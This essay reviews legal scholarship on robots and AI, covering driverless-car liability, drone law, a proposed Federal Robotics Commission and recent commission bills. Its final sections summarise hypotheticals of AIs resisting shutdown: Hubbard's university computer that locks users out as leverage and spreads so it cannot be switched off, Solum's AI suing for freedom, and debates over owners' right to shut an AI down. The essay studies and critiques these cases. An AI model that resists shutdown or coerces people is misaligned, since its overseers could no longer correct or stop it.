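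Vladeck's scheme has some odd results. Mrs Arnold may get nothing if the car detected her at 12 feet, because everyone understands what happened and no affordable design would have saved her, but she gets paid in full if the car behaved inexplicably. Her injuries could be identical in both cases, and in both she ran into the road without looking, so she doesn't fit his description of a person hurt through no fault of her own. Victims would also have a reason to argue that an accident was inexplicable, and companies a reason to argue that it wasn't, which would require the same expensive experts that Vladeck was trying to do without. Making companies pay for every crash their cars cause would be simpler, but he didn't go that far.

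Vladeck's essay is also unusual for this literature in citing Bostrom. He opens with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew, and asks what would happen if a machine came to hold values its creators never intended. In a footnote he cites Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligent machines as emerging evidence that machines can learn to break rules to preserve themselves, but the paper is a theoretical argument and reports no such evidence. Vladeck then says that his own essay requires only machines that can learn, and moves from the AI risk community's central worry to a problem about road accidents.

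Later writers have kept returning to foreseeability. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argued that neither product liability nor negligence is adequate for robots whose actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* proposes holding those who deploy such machines liable somewhat as employers are liable for what their employees do at work. In 2026 American courts still mostly decide these cases under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and no state appears to have adopted Vladeck's rule.

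### Shields for manufacturers

Marchant and Lindor worried that tort law would make manufacturers pay too much. They expected lawsuits to force any driverless car that crashed more than ordinary cars off the market, but thought liability might also deter companies from selling a safer one. In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of only 130. Without a driver to blame, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant because it is responsible for the finished product and usually has the most money.

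Some invented figures illustrate their point. Suppose automation prevented nine in ten of those crashes, and courts blamed the car for half of the remaining 547. Society would avoid more than 4,900 crashes, but the manufacturers that made this possible would be liable for about 270 instead of 130.

Earlier lawsuits gave the scholars mixed evidence. Drivers had often won when they claimed that faulty cruise control made their cars accelerate, and one received $375,000. But in 1949, when a plane on autopilot hit another plane, the judge blamed the pilot for not keeping a lookout. That reasoning protects the manufacturer only if a human is still supposed to be watching.

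Marchant and Lindor discussed several protections for manufacturers. Under the assumption of risk defence, people who knowingly accept a danger can't sue over it afterwards. This might work against the owner of a driverless car, but hardly against a pedestrian who never accepted the danger. A legislature could also limit liability directly, or federal safety standards could override claims under state law. Chopra had warned at We Robot that an industry may come to dominate the agency that writes its safety standards. Any of these limits would also leave some injured people to bear their own losses.

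Eight years later Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, still thought manufacturers were right to worry. Fear of liability may well have slowed the industry, but by 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

Calo (2011) wanted to shield a different group of companies from liability, the manufacturers of open robots. "Open Robotics" compared personal robots to the personal computers of the 1970s and repeated Honda's prediction, which proved wrong, that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars. Personal computers had succeeded partly because anyone could write software for them, and Calo hoped that robots would be open in the same way. An open robot has no fixed purpose, runs other people's programs and can do physical damage, so its manufacturer can't estimate what it might have to pay for. Calo feared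 that investors would choose closed robots that did only a few things.

So he proposed that manufacturers of open robots should be immune from lawsuits over what users do with them. Congress had already given similar immunity to websites for what their users post and to gun manufacturers for crimes committed with their guns. If the owner of a kitchen robot installed a stranger's juggling program and the robot threw a knife, the victim couldn't sue the manufacturer, but someone hurt when the robot's arm fell off because of a bad weld still could.

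Marchant and Lindor quote Calo's own remark that it is "extremely difficult to discover whether software, as opposed to hardware" caused a glitch. This difficulty gives manufacturers a good reason to want immunity, but it also means that a court often couldn't tell whether the immunity applied. Hubbard's general objection also applies, since immunity takes money from injured people to encourage an industry that may not need the help.

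By 2015 Calo himself doubted that Congress would grant immunity for open robots. Part of the case for protecting websites was free speech, which has little to do with a robot that breaks someone's arm. He wrote in a footnote that more speech may be the answer to bad speech, but "the solution to arson is not more fire". He still thought that robotics needed openness as much as the Internet had. As of 2026, Congress has not passed a general immunity for open robots.

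### Nevada's definition of a driverless car

In 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law authorising driverless cars. The statute defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a human operator's active intervention. The legislators were presumably thinking of Google's test cars, but the definition arguably also covered luxury cars that could already park themselves or keep their distance from the car in front. The law required anyone operating an autonomous vehicle to have a special endorsement on their driving licence, so ordinary owners of these luxury cars could have broken the law by driving them without one.

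Nevada replaced the definition in 2013. The new text, which Calo quotes, excludes driver-assistance features such as emergency braking, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless, alone or in combination, they allow the car to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. This is better because it depends on what the human has to do and doesn't require a definition of artificial intelligence. It still isn't obvious at what point assistance turns into driving. Some of the lane-correction systems Calo describes only alert the driver, while others provide resistance in the steering wheel.

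The 2013 law also included a limited version of the liability shield Calo had proposed for robots. If another company converts an ordinary car into a driverless one, the original manufacturer isn't liable for resulting injuries unless they were caused by a defect that was already there when the car left the factory. This rule is easier to apply than the one proposed for open robots, because a conversion is a single identifiable event.

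The distinction between assisting a driver and driving still matters in court. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system, and awarded $243 million against the company. The driver had taken his eyes off the road, so under the reasoning of 1949 he might have borne all the blame. As of 2026, federal regulators set vehicle safety standards, while state law mostly determines where driverless cars may operate and who pays when they crash.

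### Drones over back gardens

Congress dealt with drones earlier and more directly. In February 2012 it ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, to plan for civilian drones to share the sky with other aircraft by 30 September 2015. In the meantime the FAA treated commercial drone flights as forbidden unless it had approved them. It relied on a 2007 policy notice and had never made a formal rule on the subject.

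Raphael Pirker tested that position. In October 2011 he flew a foam model glider with a camera over the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. The FAA accused him of reckless flying, including through a tunnel with cars in it and straight at a person who had to duck, and fined him $10,000. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft separately, and that under the agency's new interpretation someone who threw a paper aeroplane would be operating an aircraft. For some months, including when We Robot held its drone panel, it was unclear whether the FAA had any power over small drones.

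The National Transportation Safety Board reversed the decision that November. It held that an aircraft is any device used for flight in the air, whatever its size and whether or not anyone is on board. Pirker settled two months later for $1,100 and admitted nothing. The broad definition helped the regulator, although a broad definition in Nevada had covered ordinary motorists. The FAA missed the deadline Congress had set and issued general rules for small commercial drones in 2016.

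Those rules concern safety and offer little guidance on what a landowner can do when a drone hovers over the garden. Under an old rule, landowners owned the air above their land without limit. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 1946 in *United States v. Causby*, a case about military planes that flew so low over a North Carolina farm that chickens panicked, flew into the walls and died. The court held that landowners control as much of the air as they can occupy or use with the land, and that the public may fly higher up, but it didn't set an exact boundary. This mattered little while aircraft generally kept to 500 feet or more, but small drones mostly fly below 400 feet. Calo thought the question was interesting but not really new, since courts had already recognized that a bullet crossing someone's land can be a trespass.

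Privacy was a harder problem. The Supreme Court had decided in the 1980s that police didn't need a warrant to look into a back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet or a helicopter at 400, partly because members of the public could lawfully fly there too. Drones make this reasoning troubling because the more of them there are, the less reasonable it becomes to expect privacy from above. The police also couldn't afford to keep a helicopter over a suspect's house all week, as they might with a drone. In 2013 Idaho and Illinois passed their own limits on domestic drones.

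Private drones were harder to restrict, because the First Amendment protects a good deal of filming. In "Drone Federalism" (2013), Margot Kaminski argued that Congress should leave private drones to the states, which could try different balances between privacy and speech. One drawback is that a drone can cross a state line in seconds, but so can a car, and traffic rules differ between states. Calo had been almost hopeful about drones in a 2011 essay, arguing that most modern surveillance is invisible and that a flying camera outside the window might finally provoke people into updating privacy law.

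In a paper for We Robot in 2014, Froomkin and Colangelo asked what people may legally do to a robot that frightens them. People can clearly defend themselves against a machine that is attacking them, so the two concentrated on machines that trespass or seem to be spying. A landowner can ordinarily use reasonable force to protect property, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what the landowner knows. Someone who sees a drone at a bedroom window can't tell whether it is recording, whether it is armed, or whose it is, and it will be gone, perhaps with pictures, before the police arrive. Froomkin and Colangelo concluded that people should have fairly broad rights to defend their privacy, at least while drones were new, and that even violent self-help might often be reasonable.

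One objection to shooting down a drone is that the falling bullets could hurt someone. Another comes from the Pirker case. If a drone is an aircraft, shooting it down may be a federal crime, because the statute against destroying aircraft makes no exception for small ones. A Kentucky man who shot down a drone over his garden in 2015 persuaded a local judge to dismiss the charges, but that decision doesn't bind any other court.

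Froomkin and Colangelo knew that some harmless drones would be destroyed under their rule, but thought better information would reduce the number. They proposed banning armed robots, requiring robots to carry lights or markings that show what they can do, and giving each one a serial number linked to its owner. The FAA has since adopted something similar to the last idea. Most drones must now broadcast an identification number and their location, although the public can't look up the owner's name. As of 2026, the FAA decides how drones may fly, privacy and trespass rules still vary by state, and anyone who shoots down a drone still risks prosecution.

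### Armed robots

On armed robots, the scholars asked who is responsible for an unlawful killing, a question Vladeck left to the law of war in a footnote. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame a programmer or commander who couldn't have predicted the choice, and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. The law of war seems to leave a similar gap, since it holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes when they knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. But the gap is probably narrower than Sparrow thought. A court could punish an officer as reckless for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town. It would be harder to blame an officer whose weapon had worked properly for years and then killed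 civilians for no reason anyone could find. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban and preferred to let standards develop gradually, partly because they thought automation was inevitable. In 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so responsibility still depends on the general law of war and each country's own military law.

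## What would the Federal Robotics Commission have done?

Nevada had to rewrite its definition of a driverless car within two years, and the FAA lost its first case over a small drone before winning on appeal. Calo (2014) thought such problems came partly from officials' lack of experience with robots. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, his paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a small federal agency staffed by people who had that experience. He called the idea a thought experiment.

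### Borrowing engineers from NASA

Calo starts with Toyota drivers' complaints that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. NHTSA lacked the expertise to assess how the software and hardware interacted, so it asked NASA, whose engineers build partly autonomous machines and send them to other planets. In February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was no electronic cause. Calo writes that NASA had been able to clear Toyota's software.

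He thought this worked as an emergency measure but couldn't last. Google was planning cars with far more complex software than a 2010 Toyota, Amazon wanted to deliver parcels by drone, and NASA needed its engineers for its own work, such as repairing space stations.

A permanent staff of experts would have spared NHTSA the search for help, but it probably wouldn't have ended the argument about Toyota's software. In 2013, the year before the paper came out, an Oklahoma jury ruled against Toyota after hearing a software expert criticise the company's code. As Karnow had noted in the 1990s, nobody can test software completely, so no team of engineers could have ruled out a bug.

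Calo cited as precedents several agencies that Congress had created after a new technology arrived: the Federal Railroad Administration, the FAA and the Federal Radio Commission, which became the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which he traced partly to the work of organising vaccination. Three months later, he wrote more firmly in Scientific American's *Why We Need a Federal Agency on Robotics* that not having a robotics agency would go against precedent.

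The economist Veronique de Rugy disputed the railway example in *Regulatory Robophobia*, an early 2015 column in Reason. Congress first responded to the railways in 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, and she argued that the railway companies promptly captured it, so that it served them instead of the public. The Federal Railroad Administration dates only from 1966, when Americans had been travelling by train for more than a century. Another weakness of Calo's precedents is that most of these agencies make rules or issue licences, and he wanted his commission to do neither. The disease control agency, which mostly studies and advises, is probably the closest match.

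### What the agencies were getting wrong

Calo called the government's work on robots "hopelessly piecemeal". People who discussed driverless cars rarely mentioned drones, although both raise questions about safety and privacy and make people uneasy. The FAA at first said its expertise was in safety, not civil liberties, and took up drone privacy only under heavy outside pressure. Laws against drone surveillance usually covered only unmanned aircraft, so the police could still use a robot that climbs walls, a robot thrown through a window, or a camera strapped to a bird, which Calo said was an old technique coming back into use.

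Some of the problems Calo described were about public reaction more than law. He expected driverless cars to prevent many crashes but also to cause a few that no human driver would. A car might be excellent at avoiding both shopping trolleys and prams, and still make a terrible choice when it met one of each at the same time. Calo imagined the headline "Robot Car Kills Baby To Avoid Groceries" and thought it could end autonomous driving in the United States. People would then go back to driving themselves, and more of them would die.

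His financial example concerns software that trades shares faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the stock market lost a significant part of its value within minutes, and four years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seemed to him no closer to a solution. He then described a program that learns to predict when a share price will jump. Traders feed it seemingly harmless facts, which it combines with public information to work out, in effect, something that only company insiders are supposed to know. The traders profit without understanding why. Under SEC rules, a trader must be aware of the secret information to commit insider trading, so prosecuting anyone might be impossible.

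A less familiar example is the cognitive radio, which picks its own frequency and power from moment to moment, whereas ordinary radios keep to a fixed frequency so that they don't interfere with each other. A cognitive radio could use an emergency channel while the fire brigade is silent, so many more devices could share crowded airwaves. But a faulty one could drown out an ambulance crew, and a hacker could make a radio in San Francisco operate as if it were in the mountains of Colorado. The FCC had been studying the technology for ten years. Some engineers proposed algorithms to identify and punish misbehaving radios, and said this was feasible. Existing users of the airwaves, such as the Navy, might still object that the risk of interference was too great, and Calo doubted that the FCC could judge between them and the engineers without help.

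His example of an agency moving too fast was the Food and Drug Administration, which some critics thought had approved surgical robots too readily by treating robotic surgery as a version of keyhole surgery. An official who knew only keyhole surgery might not think to ask what happens when the robot glitches. The surgical team then has to finish by hand, and the patient spends longer under anaesthetic.

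### Six tasks and no powers

The commission would start with a handful of engineers and specialists in human-computer interaction, working with experts in law and policy. Calo's Brookings paper lists six tasks for it. It would fund basic research in robotics, attract skilled technologists who might otherwise avoid government, and advise other federal agencies. It would also advise lawmakers at every level, bring together companies, officials, academics and non-profit groups from the United States and abroad, and file briefs in lawsuits about complicated software and hardware. Calo hoped that a decent salary and the glamour of robots would attract good people.

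The commission would advise other agencies about robots but would have no power to make rules or punish anyone. It would not start from the precautionary principle, which forbids a new use until its makers have shown it to be safe. Calo thought a general enforcement regime would be "highly undesirable" at such an early stage. If Amazon wanted to deliver parcels by drone over Seattle, the FAA would still decide whether to allow it, and the commission would explain to the FAA how the drones navigate.

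Advice like this helps only when officials lack knowledge. Nevada's legislators would probably have written a better definition with an engineer's help, but an engineer can't tell the FAA how much risk from falling parcels the public should accept. Several of the disputes Calo describes, including the one over cognitive radio, are partly about who should bear a risk, and the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about that.

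### Whether Washington needed another agency

When Calo described the idea in public, people often asked whether the country needed another federal agency. He conceded that agencies can be inefficient and that industries can capture them, but said this was an old debate that had little to do with robots. He also denied that regulation always hinders innovation, and pointed out that Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars.

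Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, predicted in *Problems with precautionary principle minded tech regulation a federal robotics commission* (Technology Liberation Front, 2014) that the commission would acquire sweeping powers whatever Calo intended. He noticed that Calo had ruled out rule-making only "in any initial incarnation". His suspicion was reasonable, since Calo also wrote that he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that might one day regulate robots in earnest.

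Thierer's general claim, that few purely advisory agencies stay advisory, is weaker. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes since 1967 and still can't impose safety standards on carmakers or airlines. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, didn't become a regulator either, because Congress closed it in 1995.

Ronald Bailey feared, in Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, that the commission would do to robotics what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. But that agency can refuse to license a reactor, and Calo's commission would have had no such power. The comparison works only if Thierer's prediction about the commission's powers comes true. Much of the worry about regulatory capture depends on the same prediction. De Rugy quoted an FAA official who said that pilots and photographers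 reported unapproved drone operators for taking their business, and that the agency would investigate. Established companies gain more from influencing an agency that can ground their competitors than from influencing one that gives advice, although a commission that handed out research money would still have attracted lobbyists.

Thierer also questioned the economics. Calo had warned that countries with better legal preparation would overtake the United States in innovation for the first time since steam power, and Thierer asked whether America had needed a Federal Steam Agency. The Clinton administration decided in 1997 to let private companies lead the development of the Internet, and American companies came to dominate it. Calo replied, in effect, that the government could take a hands-off approach to the Internet because, unlike robots, it couldn't physically injure anyone.

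A more practical objection was that existing bodies could do the job. Calo named three candidates: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House's science office, which had employed a serious roboticist, and the Congressional Research Service. He admitted that they could manage in theory, but each had a narrower purpose, such as setting standards or answering questions from Congress. He thought it would be awkward for one of them to start advising courts and states as well, so he preferred a new agency.

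Roboticists had mixed opinions. Frank Tobe, who published a robotics newsletter, complained in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo had left out the federal robotics research programme, two groups of interested members of Congress and the industry's national roadmap. He added that nobody can regulate robots before agreeing on what a robot is. Andra Keay, who ran an industry group in Silicon Valley, thought one central agency could never be enough for machines used in almost every area of life. In Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014), she nevertheless supported a US commission, along with a global think tank and perhaps a robotics division inside NASA. She also wondered whether lawyers were the right people to set the agenda.

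Others proposed alternatives to the commission. Thierer suggested giving the advisory work to the National Science Foundation or to a loose group of experts and institutions, because a single agency is "a single point of failure". In a footnote, Calo mentioned Jathan Sadowski's plan to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Gary Marchant, who had written about liability for driverless cars, and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed "governance coordinating committees", one for each emerging technology. Each committee would track what agencies, companies and professional bodies were already doing, look for gaps and overlaps, and try to get the parties to fix them, often through voluntary codes instead of statutes. This addresses Calo's complaint about piecemeal policy more directly than his own proposal does. But such a committee depends on other people's expertise, so it wouldn't have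 helped NHTSA analyze Toyota's software.

RoboLaw's researchers doubted that there was much of a gap to fill. According to Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), existing law regulates any robot from the moment it exists, and would do the same for a time machine invented tomorrow. This is partly right, since laws against theft would still apply to someone who used a time machine to steal. But Calo argued that existing law would sometimes produce bad results, and that officials wouldn't recognise them.

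### Doctorow's objection

Cory Doctorow argued against a separate law for robots in a *Guardian* column in April 2014. The column, which he summarised in Craphound's *Why I don't believe in robots* (2014), argues that a robot is a machine like a car or a sewing machine, and that the software on the computer controlling it makes it a robot. Because that computer is general-purpose, any rule about what the robot may do is a rule about which programs people may run. Doctorow thought no such rule could work. For example, a law can ban the 3D printing of guns, but in practice nobody can stop a printer's owner from running the instructions.

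Calo replied that robots act on the world "physically, or at least directly", and that courts already treat physical harm differently. His main example was again the word processor that destroys a manuscript. He added that Facebook's immunity for its users' posts and apps probably wouldn't protect a company selling drone apps if one of those apps sent a drone into somebody's face.

This is a good answer for drones and cars, but it covers less of Calo's paper than he suggests. A trading algorithm has no body, and the harm it does is financial. The two "bots" he discusses elsewhere in the paper have no bodies either. One buys random things on Amazon, and the other posts invented praise of Fox News presenters on Twitter. To include these programs, he has to rely on the phrase "or at least directly", and if that phrase covers a program that buys and sells shares, it also covers a good deal of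 ordinary software. Thierer concluded that a robotics commission would soon become a computing commission.

Calo's second reply doesn't depend on robots having bodies. Even if robots are just computers, he wrote, computers now act on the world with no human involved, and few civilian officials understand them, so the government would still need the experts. This seems the better argument, though it supports a commission on complex software, with robots as one part of its work.

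### How close the proposal came to general AI

Such a commission could easily have taken an interest in general AI. Calo refers to "robotics and artificial intelligence" throughout, and expects them to be the next transformative technology. He wants the commission to help with "artificial intelligence problems" in finance and radio. He writes that the law doesn't know how to handle emergent behaviour that could be "potentially catastrophic", but the catastrophe he has in mind is a stock market crash. He lists the dangers of robots as privacy, labour, physical safety "and so on". The paper never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence, even in the footnotes.

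Some of his readers connected the proposal with superintelligent machines. Bailey ended his post by recommending his own article "Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?", without explaining how the two subjects were related. As an example of the hype that was giving robotics a bad name, Tobe quoted a headline about the paper which joked that the machine overlords would win without a robotics agency.

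Three of the six tasks might have helped with general AI. Recruiting technologists would probably have mattered most, because it would have given the government its own people to judge what AI companies were building. Those people could have warned lawmakers. They could also have brought companies, foreign officials and the AI risk community together in 2015, when the companies had less money at stake.

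The commission's other tasks fit general AI badly. Calo wanted research money to solve the technical problems that held robots back, which would have made machines more capable, and he didn't suggest spending any of it on keeping them under control. The agencies he wanted the commission to advise each oversaw a product or market, such as cars, drones or shares, and none was responsible for a company training a very capable system on its own servers. The commission's briefs would have been useful only once there was a lawsuit, which usually means that someone has already been hurt. Courts can learn from one car crash before the next, but they might never hear another case if people lost control of a superintelligence.

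The commission also couldn't have demanded information from a company, tested a system or delayed its release. These limits were deliberate, and reasonable for vacuum cleaners and delivery drones. With general AI, they would have meant that the best-informed people in government could only report the problem to someone else, and in 2014 it wasn't clear who that would be.

### The commissions Congress has considered since

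Congress never created the agency, and the White House's 2016 report on AI relied on existing regulators. The idea of a national robotics commission returned in 2025 with a different purpose. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed a National Security Commission on Advanced Robotics in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). The commission's twelve members, four of them sitting members of Congress, would have studied how to secure "American dominance" in advanced robots, mainly for defence. They would also have studied ethical and legal questions and the risks of using robots in war.

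In February 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and two colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). On 4 June four senators introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). Both bills would create an 18-member Commission on American Leadership in Robotics to study competitiveness, supply chains, the workforce and national security. The commission would have two years to write its final report and would close 18 months after that. Both bills went to committee, and neither appears to have gone further.

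All three texts include a definition covering machines that can sense their environment, process what they sense, and "are organized to act directly upon their environment". This wording is very close to Calo's and may derive from it, but little else in the texts comes from him. The House bill requires members to be experts in robotics or its uses, and the U.S. Senate version adds experts in economic competitiveness. Neither bill reserves a place for lawyers or mentions AI, accidents, liability or privacy. Calo wanted a commission to stop officials making avoidable mistakes and to keep the United States ahead of other countries, and the bills keep only the second reason. *Hickenlooper, McCormick, Heinrich, Young Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish National Commission* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, presents the Senate bill as a response to dependence on foreign-made robots.

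The roboticists Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura write in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) that the United States imports most of its basic industrial robots, and that researchers and companies are still looking for a cohesive national strategy. Calo made much the same complaint about piecemeal policy twelve years earlier, though he was concerned with regulation rather than manufacturing.

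The nearest thing today to Calo's "repository of expertise" is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which deals with AI instead of robots. Its technical staff test advanced models, largely by agreement with the companies that make them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill, also by Obernolte, that would establish the centre in law. The centre is part of NIST, one of the bodies Calo had considered for the role but did not choose.

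## Did any legal scholars write about human-level AI?

Several did, a few at length. The subject hardly came up at We Robot, apart from the robot judge and perhaps Hall's paper on machine agency, but law reviews had been publishing articles about thinking machines for decades. Most asked whether such a machine could be a legal person. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) traces the question to Christopher Stone's 1972 article on whether trees should be able to sue. Stone wondered in a footnote if the same reasoning might apply to computers.

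In 1991 Steven Goldberg argued that self-aware computers might change the legal definition of death. He thought people want to see humans as unique, so if machines became conscious, courts might define human life by a quality other than consciousness, such as the capacity for social interaction. Solum found this unconvincing, partly because a conscious machine might well be sociable too.

### Crime by machine

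In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig asked, in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, how the law should deal with intelligent machines that commit crimes. He thought advances in computing had only recently made it possible for a creature to turn on its creator, as in the old story. He reviewed what such machines could already do, or could do in theory, and sorted their harmful behaviour into four categories.

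His comparisons for such machines range roughly from a product to a legal person. Somewhere in the middle is "diminished capacity", a category for people who can't fully control or understand what they do. The more a machine resembles a person, the easier it is to blame the machine instead of its maker. But each comparison assigns responsibility after the harm, and none would help stop a machine that had turned on its creator.

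### An AI as trustee

Solum wanted to make progress on the philosophical question of whether a machine could think. He suspected that a court would have to be more practical about it than philosophers were, so he invented two legal cases.

One concerns a trustee, a person or company that holds and manages property for someone else. A program takes over this job in three stages. At first it helps a human trustee by investing the money, paying the beneficiaries and filing the tax return. Then people who set up trusts notice that the investments do worse when the human overrules the program, so they instruct the trustee to always follow its investment advice. One human can now look after tens of thousands of trusts and does little except sign documents. Finally, someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, either to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

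American law let people, governments and corporations serve as trustees, but no court had considered whether a program could. One objection is that nobody could hold a program responsible. It has no money to compensate the beneficiaries if it invests carelessly, but Solum thought it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Nobody can imprison it for theft either. He replied that if prison exists to deter thieves, a program that can't steal doesn't need deterring, which is a reason to prefer it. He admitted that this argument works less well if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

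Solum's reply about theft assumes, as he explained in a footnote, that the program was built to carry out the purposes of the trust. A sufficiently intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by collecting secret information from other AIs and trading shares on it. Solum's description of the case in 1992 ruled this out, so he didn't have to discuss it further. Calo used a similar example of insider trading in his Brookings paper 22 years later.

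The other objection is that a trustee needs judgement. Suppose the terms of a trust require the trustee to buy Russian imperial bonds, and then the revolution makes them worthless. A human would stop, but a simple program might keep buying because the price was low. A trustee must also be fair, such as when one beneficiary needs more income now and another will inherit whatever is left. If someone sues, the trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money.

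A trust could avoid much of this by bringing in a human when trouble starts. Solum rejected the objection that the human would then have been the real trustee all along. If a man asks a friend to manage a trust for his children, and they agree that a lawyer will take over if anyone sues, nobody would call the lawyer the real trustee before that happens.

But under the law, anyone who may manage a simple trust may also manage the most complicated one, so a program would need to cope with new situations, decide fairly and handle a lawsuit before it could serve as a trustee at all. Solum thought a machine that passed the Turing test would be more than good enough. In his view, whether it had an inner life would be legally irrelevant, because only its ability to do the job should matter.

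### An AI that sues for its freedom

In the other case, an AI that can hold a conversation, invent things and run a factory claims that nobody may own it. Its lawyer sues the owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Solum set this case in the indefinite future and cited a forecast by the inventor Raymond Kurzweil that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070.

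The owner might argue that only human beings have constitutional rights. Corporations have some, including free speech, but these may stand in for the rights of their shareholders, so the example doesn't help the AI much. Solum thought that refusing rights to a being just because it wasn't human was like refusing them to slaves because they weren't white. He admitted that this was an intuition and wouldn't persuade someone who thought morality applied only between humans.

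The owner might also argue that the machine lacks something, such as a soul, consciousness, understanding, feelings or free will. Solum thought courts in a country with many religions shouldn't rely on claims about souls. For consciousness, he imagined a trial in which the AI testifies that it is conscious and the owner's lawyer says it only acts that way. The AI's lawyer replies that the same doubt applies to other people, since nobody can look into their minds either. The jurors would probably decide from their own experience of AIs outside court.

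Solum expected jurors to have little patience with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside the room think he understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them. Solum took the underlying worry more seriously than he thought a jury would, because someone might build a machine that showed only the outward signs of consciousness. He thought the best evidence of consciousness would be an AI that behaved like a person, together with a scientific finding that its behaviour came from processes similar to those in the human mind.

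Finally, the owner might appeal to John Locke, who argued that people own what they make by their labour. By this reasoning parents would own their children, unless, as Locke thought, God makes them. Solum concluded that nobody could settle the question of legal personhood until daily dealings with AIs made it urgent. In 2016 *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, returned to both of his cases.

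Solum considered whether AIs with legal rights might take over, since they could be cleverer than people and effectively immortal. He called this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, compared it to the film *Terminator 2* and found it hard to take seriously. He added that if the danger were real, the solution would be "not to create them in the first place". This discussion takes up one paragraph of a 57-page essay and doesn't address who would stop people from creating them.

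He also argued in that paragraph that the danger would be no reason to deny AIs legal personhood. This seems wrong, because if a machine has a right not to be switched off, its owner may need a court's permission to do it, and in an emergency the delay could matter. Later in the essay he imagines a device with a big red button marked "Obey", which forces an AI to follow orders. The AI risk community would have welcomed such a button, but Solum brings it up only to ask whether an AI would still have free will if someone could override its decisions.

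### The university computer

Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) came closer to describing a loss of control. The article begins with a university's computer system announcing on every screen that it is now a person and refuses to be a slave. The system offers the university 70 per cent of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Until they reach an agreement, no desktop computer will work while connected to the Internet. Trying to shut the system down seems useless because it has merged with large systems at other universities, government offices and major businesses.

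Hubbard treated this as a legal claim, where a researcher worried about AI risk would have treated it as an emergency. He divided the claim into two parts: that the machine has the same relevant capacities as a human, and that it therefore has a right to own itself. To pass his proposed test for these capacities, the machine must be able to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication. It must have a sense of being a self, with a plan for its life that it cares about achieving. It must also be able to live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

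The requirement that a person be a self with a plan has a long history in philosophy. Locke described a person as a thinking being that can recognise itself as the same being at different times, and the political philosopher John Rawls thought of a human life as lived according to a plan. Hubbard argued that any artificial being that passes the test should own itself unless there is a very good reason to deny this, and he applied the same test to corporations and to modified humans and animals. He left open which wider political rights should follow.

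The university's computer may still meet the community requirement even though it locks people out of their computers to get what it wants, because mutual self-interest is enough and workers on strike do something similar. The university has a harder problem if the machine fails the test. A court could then declare it property, but the university still couldn't switch it off.

Hubbard spends about five pages of the article on how to limit or shape technology so that artificial beings don't replace humans as the dominant species, compared with eighteen on science fiction. He considers controlling the technology, limiting the machines' rights, and whether the problem is real at all. He concludes that the law should recognise self-ownership for machines that pass the test, and that people should look for a way to coexist with them peacefully, preferably in a shared political community. Hubbard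 had therefore already thought about machines displacing humanity when he brought his paper on robot injuries, which leaves the subject out, to We Robot a year later.

### Copy or vote

James Boyle of Duke Law School, another scholar of Internet law, wrote "Endowed by Their Creator?" for Brookings in 2011. In one of his examples, an AI announces that it has become self-aware, and nobody seems able to disprove it. Boyle explored arguments for and against letting its owners shut it down but did not settle the question. He was confident, though, that constitutional law would have to classify artificial beings of some kind in the coming century.

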